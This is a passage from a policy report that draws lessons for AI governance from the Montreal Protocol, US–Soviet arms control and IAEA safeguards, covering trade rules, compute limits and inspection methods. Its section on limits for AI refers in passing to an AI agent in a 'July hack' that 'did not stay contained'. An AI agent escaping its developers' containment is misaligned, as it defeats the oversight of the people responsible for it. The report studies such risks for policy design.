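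Donors had contributed $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. A developing country can notify the parties that it cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived. Nobody can begin non-compliance proceedings against that country while the parties consider its claim, which gives donors some reason to keep their promise.

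Trade rules put pressure on countries that stayed out of the protocol. From 1990 members could not import CFCs or halons from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export to them. Members later banned imports from non-members of products that contained these chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member that proved it was obeying the limits could keep trading. Members also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but containing none, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. In 1993 they decided this wasn't feasible, since a customs officer would find no trace of the chemical.

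The treaty allows several exemptions. Companies went on making CFCs for asthma inhalers for years because patients needed them. Farmers obtained a more doubtful exemption for methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that sterilises soil. The parties had agreed to allow "critical uses" after the 2005 deadline where a ban would cause "significant market disruption", a vague criterion that covered strawberry growing in the United States. The American exemption for 2005 was equal to more than a third of the country's 1991 use.

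Another exemption covers feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. The parties assumed that hardly any would leak.

### Why joining came to pay

Every country would prefer that others pay to protect the ozone layer. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the protocol's trade restrictions solved this problem by making it costly to stay out once enough countries had joined.

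In a hypothetical example with ten identical countries, phasing out CFCs costs a country 6 units and gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten do it, each gains 10 − 6 = 4. But whatever the others do, each country loses 5 by taking part, because its own phase-out costs it 6 and benefits it by only 1. If each considers only its own interests, none of them joins.

Now suppose that members and non-members stop trading, and that each lost trading partner costs a country 2 units. If *k* of the other nine have joined, a country loses 2*k* by staying out and 2(9 − *k*) by joining. Its net gain from joining is

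(1 − 6) + 2*k* − 2(9 − *k*) = 4*k* − 23.

A country loses 3 by joining if five of the other nine have joined, but gains 1 if six have and 13 if all nine have. Once six countries have joined, the rest want to join too, and once all ten are in, none wants to leave. With fewer than six members, a treaty already in force would collapse.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with this danger by entering into force only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A government could therefore ratify early without having to cut off trade while most big consumers had not yet joined. In the example, a minimum of seven ratifications would have the same effect.

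Trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may doubt that members will follow through. The threat was fairly believable for CFCs because they and the products containing them were a small part of world trade, and manufacturers in member countries did not want to compete with cheaper CFC products from non-members.

South Korea, which exported a lot of electronics, joined in 1992 partly to protect those exports. Barrett's account fits that case well, but China and India held out for money, so the trade rules cannot explain everything. The United States, the largest consumer, also needed little persuading. Its Environmental Protection Agency put the treaty's benefits to the country at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer over many generations, against costs of $21 billion. By the agency's figures, the benefits would have exceeded the costs even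 if the United States had cut CFCs alone.

### What the treaty achieved

The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's staff, reported in November 2026 that the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The International Science Council cites modelling in which the treaty prevents about two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030.

Recovery is slow because the gases last for decades. Meteorological Technology International's *ozone layer on course to recover in 40 years* reports the 2022 scientific assessment's forecast that ozone over the Antarctic would return to its 1980 level around 2066. The hole also varies a good deal with the weather. WMO (2026), the UN's meteorological agency, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later, a powerful ring of polar winds helped produce the seventh largest hole in 48 years of records, according to NOAA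 (2026), the American ocean and weather agency. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* describes a study of when ozone-destroying gases will fall back to their 1980 level. The forecast date moved from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 assessment, partly because of better estimates of how long the gases survive and partly because emissions were higher than expected. Much of the extra gas leaked legally from old equipment and feedstocks, and cheating played only a minor role.

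The feedstock exemption now looks like a mistake. The parties had assumed that 0.5 per cent of feedstock production would escape, and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the typical figure at 3.6 per cent, about seven times as much, and found that production had risen. They estimate that if leaks continue at this rate, they could delay ozone recovery outside the polar regions by seven years (range 6 to 11). SciTechDaily reports that recovery would then come in 2073, compared with 2066 if companies reduced the leaks to 0.5 per cent.

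Some substitutes did harm too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many CFCs and don't destroy ozone, but they can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

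### The hidden CFC-11

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that CFC-11 was declining in the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Countries had declared almost no new production since 2010, when the worldwide ban took effect, but the measurements implied that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. The pattern of concentrations suggested that the added emissions came from eastern Asia.

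The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China. Eighteen companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with simulations of the wind, to trace about 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, chiefly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The stations covered too little of the world for the team to locate the rest.

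China inspected factories, seized CFC-11 and prosecuted some producers. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before the increase. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* modelled the effect on the ozone hole and found that it had probably been very small up to then. If much of the gas was still trapped in foam, and illegal production took another ten years to die out, the hole's recovery could be delayed by about two years.

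The treaty's own reports had not revealed any of this. Scientists caught the violation because CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample, but it still went on for years. The monitoring network is now shrinking, and WMO warns that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In November 2026 the parties discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on the arrangements. They also discussed a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, but only encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

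### Limits and trade rules for AI

Governments could count advanced chips much as they counted tonnes of CFCs, weighting them by operations per second as the treaty weights chemicals by ozone-depleting potential. But a limit on production would leave existing chips running for years, and better training methods make each chip more useful. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after two years a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would permit a model that would have taken 4 × 10²⁶ at the start. To hold ability steady, the limit would have to fall to 2.5 × 10²⁵.

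Regular adjustments could do this, and they are probably the most useful part of the Montreal Protocol to copy, but they would have to be much faster for AI. The ozone parties must receive a proposal six months before the meeting that votes on it, and an approved change normally takes another six months to take effect, so even an uncontested change takes a year. A leading developer might cross Pachocki's perplexity window in less than two months. An AI treaty could let a small technical body change the numbers within bounds the parties had agreed in advance.

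Legislatures may object to handing over that much power. In 2006 an American appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the protocol's parties on methyl bromide exemptions as binding law in the United States. Congress could avoid the problem by writing the bounds into its own statute.

The Protocol's expert panels are easier to copy, and the UN created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. But a review every four years would be almost useless for AI, and much of the important evidence is inside companies. Ozone scientists could fly their own instruments into the stratosphere, whereas an AI panel would have to rely on whatever companies chose to publish unless it had a right to see their internal test results.

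Access to chips could serve as the trade condition. Because there are so few manufacturers, members could deny the best chips to a country that refused to join, and could also close their markets to its AI services. That should work on most countries, but it would work badly on the United States or China, because each has a large market and already has many of the chips. A treaty without either of them could hardly reach Barrett's tipping point. Products made with AI also pose the same problem as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, because a customs officer cannot tell which model wrote a piece of software. Members could only ban direct access to the model itself.

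Compensation would help less for AI than it did for ozone. The Multilateral Fund could pay to convert a factory because the cost was small and easy to estimate. Nobody can say how much a government loses by forgoing a more capable model, and the loss may be far more than any fund could pay. A fund might still win over countries that host data centres or want AI for their hospitals and schools, if members offered them secure access to approved models.

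The Montreal Protocol exempts feedstocks because its parties assumed these chemicals would stay contained. Rules that cover only the AI models companies release would make the same assumption about models kept inside companies, but the agent behind the July hack did not stay contained. Lenient enforcement is also a risk for AI. A few years of illegal CFC-11 delayed ozone recovery only briefly, at most, but a few months of secret training might produce a model that nobody can withdraw.

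### Substitutes and companies with more to lose

CFCs were a sideline for the companies that made them, bringing in about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, and refrigerators still worked with a different gas. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other large business to fall back on, although Google and Meta do.

Specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures or the weather, could replace frontier AI for some purposes. But people buy frontier models for their general ability, which is also the source of much of the danger. A more promising substitute would be a general model that people can reliably control. DuPont's history somewhat supports setting limits before such a substitute exists, since a company has more reason to look for one once it can't sell the original. But a substitute can bring dangers of its own, as HFCs did and as reinforcement learning might under a perplexity limit.

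The harm from AI is also harder to measure. Scientists could record the size and depth of the ozone hole each year, and people already understood the danger of skin cancer. AI has no equivalent measure, and experts will disagree about how much an incident such as the July hack proves.

### A framework convention for AI

In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at CIGI, a Canadian think tank, proposed copying the overall structure of the ozone agreements. Governments would first agree on shared aims and institutions, then add protocols on particular problems. This would let them start before they agree on how dangerous AI is, as they did with ozone in 1985. Charles Sabel and David Victor, whose book the International Science Council discusses, credit the Montreal Protocol's success to a "thin" early consensus that left companies and regulators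 to experiment, with regular reviews to find out what worked. This approach suits AI because nobody yet knows which safeguards are best.

Others think there is no time for a first stage without limits. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence. Even the thirty months between Vienna and Montreal would be too long if Amodei is right that dangerous groups of agents could be six to twelve months away.

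A framework can also remain weak for decades. Nearly every government joined the climate convention of 1992, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 75 per cent between 1990 and 2024. AI resembles fossil fuels more than CFCs in that it has uses across the economy and some of its largest producers sell little else. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, already shows some of this weakness because it excludes national defence and lets each country decide how to apply its principles to private companies.

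The objection about speed is strong if governments negotiate the framework first and a protocol later, but they could negotiate a first protocol with real limits at the same time as the framework. The United States and China could also agree on limits between themselves and open the agreement to others later. The framework would then mainly bring in countries that don't yet train frontier models but might later host the data centres for them.

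## Arms control treaties between nuclear rivals

If the United States and China agreed on limits for AI, each would need a way to tell whether the other was keeping to them. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with nuclear weapons from the 1950s on. Their treaties mostly covered what each side could count from a distance or would let the other inspect, and the arms race continued in everything else.

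### The 1963 test ban

In 1958 American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks on banning all nuclear tests. A test in the air spreads radioactive debris that instruments can detect from far away, but an underground test was often hard to distinguish from an earthquake with the seismographs of the time. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviets regarded compulsory visits as a cover for espionage.

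By early 1963 Moscow was offering up to three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. If seismographs recorded 70 unexplained tremors in a year and five were secret tests, inspectors who visited seven sites at random would have a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one test. With three visits the chance would drop to 20 per cent. Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors and done better, but the number of visits still made a big difference to a cheater's risk of being caught.

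The two sides never resolved their dispute, and *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces the form of the final treaty to it. The August 1963 agreement banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Each side could check compliance with its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development, since both countries later conducted more tests underground than they had conducted in total before 1963.

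### SALT I and the limits of satellites

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles and bombers at existing numbers, with inspectors to verify compliance. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately decided that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either, but they saw no other way to check a freeze.

Eight years later the two governments signed a fairly similar agreement without inspectors, called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), credits better satellites for the change. By 1972 American satellites could reliably photograph silos and submarines but not missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers instead. SALT I stopped both countries from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles, which left the United States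 with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them.

Satellites had changed, and so had the nuclear balance. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, but by 1972 it had more land-based missiles than the United States.

SALT I also left a large gap, because a photograph of a silo doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile inside. By 1975 the United States had installed 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, so that

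550 × 3 = 1,650 warheads

sat in silos that would have held 550 if each missile had carried one. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles. The negotiators of SALT II, signed in 1979, found a partial answer in flight tests, which each side could follow with radar and other sensors. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, whatever it really carried. The US Senate never approved SALT II, though both sides agreed to observe it for as long as the other did.

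### The INF Treaty and the factory gate

Satellites were much less useful for monitoring the intermediate-range missiles that both sides were placing in or near Europe around 1980, because these missiles were small and travelled on trucks that could move at night. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused.

American officials then began to consider that Soviet inspectors might visit factories that made stealth aircraft or advanced radar. Critics in Washington called the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

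The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could visit the bases and support sites that each side had listed, and could watch the missiles being destroyed. Managed access rules let the inspected side shield secrets unrelated to the treaty. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

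The hardest place to check under the INF Treaty was a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals. It had built the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still building the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had nearly the same first stage, and both left the factory in sealed canisters. Inspectors could have told them apart by opening every canister, but they would also have learned a great deal about the SS-25.

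About 30 American inspectors lived next to the plant and watched its fence and gates. They measured any outgoing load big enough to hold a banned missile. If it was a missile canister, they could X-ray it with a machine called CargoScan, which showed the dimensions of the second stage. The SS-25 and SS-20 have different second stages, so the inspectors could identify the missile by checking only that part, without opening the canister. Soviet officials watched the machine closely and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

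Inspectors used neutron detectors to identify missiles in canisters already at military bases, since X-rays at the factory could not check these. The detectors could distinguish the SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the SS-25, which carried one.

The new equipment made inspections safer for the Soviet Union, and its leaders had also come to see inspections as less of a threat. Coe and Vaynman describe a Politburo meeting in August 1986 at which the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions in Europe. The politicians outvoted him. They had come to think that the generals were protecting themselves from embarrassment more than protecting the country.

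In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the treaty ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew. Mayhew and colleagues think the two sides should have made more use of the treaty's joint commission for such disputes, because governments find it hard to back down once they have accused each other in public.

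### New START

The two sides extended inspections to long-range missiles in the START I treaty of 1991. Its successor, New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had simpler procedures, partly to save money. It set three limits for each country:

- 1,550 deployed warheads, meaning warheads on missiles that are ready to launch, with each heavy bomber counting as one
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
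- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

Twice a year, each country gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations. It also notified the other country when it moved, converted or destroyed one. Each side could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage sites.

At a missile base the inspectors chose a missile, and the host's crew opened its front end. A soft cover hid the design of the warheads but let the inspectors count them. They then compared the number with the declared one. Suppose a country had secretly put extra warheads on a fifth of its missiles. Each randomly chosen missile would have an 80 per cent chance of being an honest one. If all ten visits went to missile bases, the chance of missing the fraud for a whole year would be

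0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

or 11 per cent. A few inspections can therefore check a large arsenal, provided the host has first committed itself to detailed figures that a single visit could prove false.

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), Washington and Moscow extended the treaty by five years in February 2021, but Russia then announced that it would no longer take part in verification or in the joint commission. President Putin made the announcement in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and said that Russia would still keep to the numerical limits. The United States later stopped sending its data to Russia.

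The United States could still count Russian silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on the missiles. The State Department had already reported in January 2023 that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2022. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for one more year if the United States did too, but the two governments reached no formal agreement. The treaty, which allowed only one extension, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

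### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often both gain by agreeing to stop, but they seldom do. Fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could prove its honesty by giving inspectors unrestricted access. Coe and Vaynman argue that such access would also expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. A deal has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the other side would rather attack or build more weapons.

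They express this in a mathematical model of one state that might arm and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the most a cheater can lose when the deal ends. A successful programme also ends the deal, because the new weapons soon become known. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying.

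With invented values of S = 20, G = 100 and k = 2, monitors need at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting a programme that has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent, they need a 59 per cent chance of detecting it. If the state could not safely accept inspections thorough enough to push detection above 50 per cent, a treaty would be possible for the slower weapon (10 per cent) but not the faster one (15 per cent). This is discouraging for AI, where a secret project might produce results quickly.

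Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods, including the Cold War and the years between the world wars. They calculate that the arms races of these periods make up almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, because civilian factories and reservists could quickly switch to military use and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain opposed inspections because it didn't want France to find out that British stocks of war material had run dangerously low.

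The third case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and examine the office in charge of hiding weapons programmes, but he lived in the palaces and that office also ran his personal security. The CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq mostly obstructed inspectors at these sensitive sites, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

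The interwar evidence is the most convincing because British officials wrote down their reasons at the time. Coe and Vaynman go too far in saying that the Iraq war would not have happened if inspections had posed no danger to the regime. UN inspectors returned in November 2002, entered the palaces and found no active weapons programme, but the United States still invaded four months after their return.

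The INF case also suggests that how dangerous inspections seem to a state depends partly on who leads it. The Soviet Union had much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, but Mikhail Gorbachev had since come to power. Vaynman's later work gives more weight to such changes. According to the summary of her new book in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

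The problem is worse for technology that also has civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that inspections must be more intrusive when military and civilian versions look alike, and that they reveal more sensitive information when the technology is widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. Both conditions apply to AI. A data centre training a model to plan attacks looks the same from outside as one training a model to write software, and it may hold a company's most valuable secrets.

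### The decline of verified agreements

The Alva Myrdal Centre, a research centre on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, has built a database of arms control agreements dating back to 1817. According to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, a team led by the peace researcher Magnus Öberg released the database in June 2024 and added more agreements a year later. In April 2026, about 60 professionals and students spent two days using the data to look for lessons for AI.

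*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how the parties check compliance. In the strictest group, independent inspectors have a right of access. In the next, states report on their own compliance and nobody verifies the reports. Some agreements only let the parties raise concerns with one another, and nearly 40 per cent provide for no oversight.

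Wan and colleagues counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. The figures come from a very short project, and the classification looks loose in places. The group lists SALT among the achievements of an era of independent inspection, though neither SALT agreement had any inspectors. The count also leaves out older agreements that still work, such as the treaties under which international inspectors visit chemical and nuclear plants. But the decline is real for the two largest nuclear powers, which have lost both the INF Treaty and New START since 2019.

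To test whether governments check the most dangerous weapons most carefully, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of checks, whether a state can delay or refuse them, and how far inspectors can go. START I scored highest at 59, followed by New START at 57 and the INF Treaty at 54. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans some of the deadliest weapons, scored only 19.

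The group attributes the high scores to political symmetry between Washington and Moscow, and expects AI agreements to rely more on reporting rules than on deep access to companies' systems. The scores depend on weights the group chose. They also measure a treaty's terms, not how they were carried out, so New START ranks second even though nobody carried out an inspection in its last five years.

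### Baker's early lessons for AI

In 2023 few people had studied in any detail how governments might verify compliance with a treaty on AI. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) drew on three kinds of nuclear agreement: agreements to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, agreements to limit American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.

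The strongest widely used system in each group had no known major failure. Weaker early versions did fail, most seriously in Iraq, which came close to secretly building a bomb while international inspectors were visiting its declared nuclear plants. Across the INF Treaty, START I and New START, Baker found only one accusation of serious secret cheating, the American complaint about Russia's cruise missile. Baker tentatively judged that American monitoring had been adequate.

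This record is good but short. Baker admits that nobody is known to have tried the worst violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than a treaty allows. The checks may have deterred it, or neither side may have wanted to try. The record also leaves out any violation that nobody has discovered.

Baker's advice concerns rules on training large models with specialised chips. Chips that keep a tamper-evident log of their activity would be one way to check such rules. Baker concludes that checking a treaty this way need not be harder than problems nuclear negotiators solved, but only if people start preparing long before there is a treaty. Engineers would have to develop affordable inspection methods that keep a company's data and software private, and governments would have to set up a modest inspection system early, with legal powers they could expand later.

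The history of CargoScan supports the first recommendation. The Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor factory gates in late 1983, after the first round of INF talks broke down. Engineers worked on specific designs from 1986 and built a full-scale site to test them, so negotiators had something to show the Soviets in 1987. If the Pentagon had waited for the talks to succeed, the Votkinsk problem might have prevented the treaty. Even with the early start, the work took about four years, and an inspection method for AI chips that takes as long may arrive too late.

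Good evidence also supports starting small. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites before they accepted inspectors, and let inspectors see intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. International nuclear inspections improved fastest where officials could make changes by majority vote, and slowest where each country's legislature had to approve the changes. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments also worked quickly because they didn't need approval from each legislature.

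Baker deliberately did not address whether governments would want a treaty. He assumed that they would tolerate less burden from checks on AI than from checks on nuclear weapons, because AI security was a low priority for them. The hacks of 2026 have probably made that assumption too pessimistic.

### Whether the model is spent

Some critics see the collapse of these treaties as proof that arms control doesn't work between enemies. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington becomes so attached to the process that it avoids confronting violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. It also doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider vital to their aims. If China or the United States came to see advanced AI as vital to its aims, better inspections would not persuade it to accept limits.

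Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder argument that two sides have to be open to a deal before it makes sense to discuss enforcement, and that they don't seem to be today. Wan and colleagues think verified treaties need mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable, and that such a moment ended with the hopes of the 1990s.

Mayhew and colleagues, several of whom negotiated or carried out nuclear inspections, argue that governments need verification because they don't trust each other, and that trust may grow from it later. The timing of the test ban, only ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, partly supports this. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* likewise finds that rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Mayhew and colleagues worry more that experienced negotiators will retire before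 anyone needs them again, and want governments to keep training people and testing equipment in the meantime.

The way the treaties ended favours this second view of the methods, though it gives little reason for optimism about new treaties. Neither treaty ended because its checks had missed something. American intelligence detected the Russian cruise missile, but Washington could not get Russia to give it up, and Russia left New START's inspections openly. An X-ray that shows one dimension, or a cover that hides a warhead but not its outline, would work as well between new rivals as between the old ones, once they wanted an agreement.

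An AI treaty that limited only training compute could repeat SALT I's weakness. Companies would have a strong reason to work harder on better algorithms, much as both sides put more warheads on each missile.

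## Inspecting civilian industry under the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties

Under the missile treaties, inspectors visited military bases and weapons factories. AI developers are mostly private companies with civilian customers, so the treaties that cover power stations, chemical plants and biology laboratories may be a closer precedent. Much of the equipment in these places has both peaceful and military uses. For example, a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In 1946 the American government proposed putting such plants under international rather than national control.

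### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a commission on atomic energy, and Dean Acheson's committee at the State Department asked five consultants for a plan. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Seven weeks of work produced Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The committee agreed with the consultants that an agency with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope. The first steps in making reactor fuel and bomb material are identical, so inspectors would have had to guess what each government meant to do with its plants.

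The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority instead. According to the extracts in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the production plants and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and run less dangerous reactors under licence. Since nobody else could lawfully mine uranium, a secret mine would be a violation whatever its purpose.

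Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of the plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. This reopened a question that Moscow thought it had settled, because the Soviet Union had insisted that on security matters the commission answer to the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto, according to a study published by the US Congress in 1972.

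Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order by banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and hand over its uranium early on, while the United States could go on making bombs until a later, unspecified stage. Stalin was also building a bomb, which inspectors would probably have found. On the American side, the army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and the congressional study cites a historian who thought this made the bomb more worth protecting.

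The commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, ended its remaining chances. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws the more hopeful lesson that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But that support has to include the rival the scheme is meant to restrain. An AI treaty that let the leading country keep its strongest models while others opened their data centres would have the same flaw as the American plan.

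### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Hatz reports the argument that this shared interest made possible the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must pursue disarmament. The others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, and in return they get help with peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

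The IAEA, founded in 1957, carries out the safeguards. It inspects the five nuclear-armed members only at civilian sites that they volunteer, and they can withdraw material from inspection.

### How safeguards work

A government begins by declaring its nuclear material and the design of each facility that handles it. For a new plant it must send the first design information as soon as it decides to build. The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and inspectors periodically check the books against the physical stock:

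material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

At most power stations the fuel comes in numbered assemblies, so the answer should be exactly zero. It seldom is at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, because measurements of liquids and powders are imprecise and some material sticks in the pipes. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, puts the usual discrepancy at 0.5 to 1 per cent of what passes through. A small plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year, of which 1 per cent is plutonium, could therefore be unsure about as much as

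80,000 kg × 0.01 × 0.01 = 8 kg of plutonium.

Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. Inspectors check both, count or measure the material, and take samples for analysis. The agency's director general reports the results to a board of 35 countries. If the board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it must report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

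The stated aim of IAEA safeguards is "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Detection is timely if it comes before the state could turn the material into weapon parts. The agency assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

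| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

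These goals determine how often inspectors visit. They need to check separated plutonium about once a month, but fresh low-enriched fuel only once a year. The agency can allow longer intervals in countries where it has found no sign of hidden nuclear work.

Cochran thinks the figures are too generous. By his estimate, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so a monthly check could come three weeks too late. He also cites work that would cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current size. More seriously, he argues that even prompt detection would leave diplomats no time to stop a state that was ready to assemble a weapon. Frequent checks can still deter a government, but only if discovery is likely to have consequences that it fears.

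### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Inspectors who check a state's accounts of its nuclear material can verify only what the state has declared. Before 1991 Iraq worked on enriching uranium in undeclared buildings, some of them at a research centre that inspectors visited regularly. The IAEA started a reform programme in 1993, which led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the protocol must report much more about their nuclear industry and admit inspectors to places they have not declared, often at a day's notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to collect dust, because an enrichment plant is likely to shed particles that reveal how far it has enriched uranium.

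The Additional Protocol improved safeguards, but joining it is voluntary. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements had the protocol in force. In 75 of those 137, the International Atomic Energy Agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. In all other states, it could conclude at most that the material the government had declared was in peaceful use.

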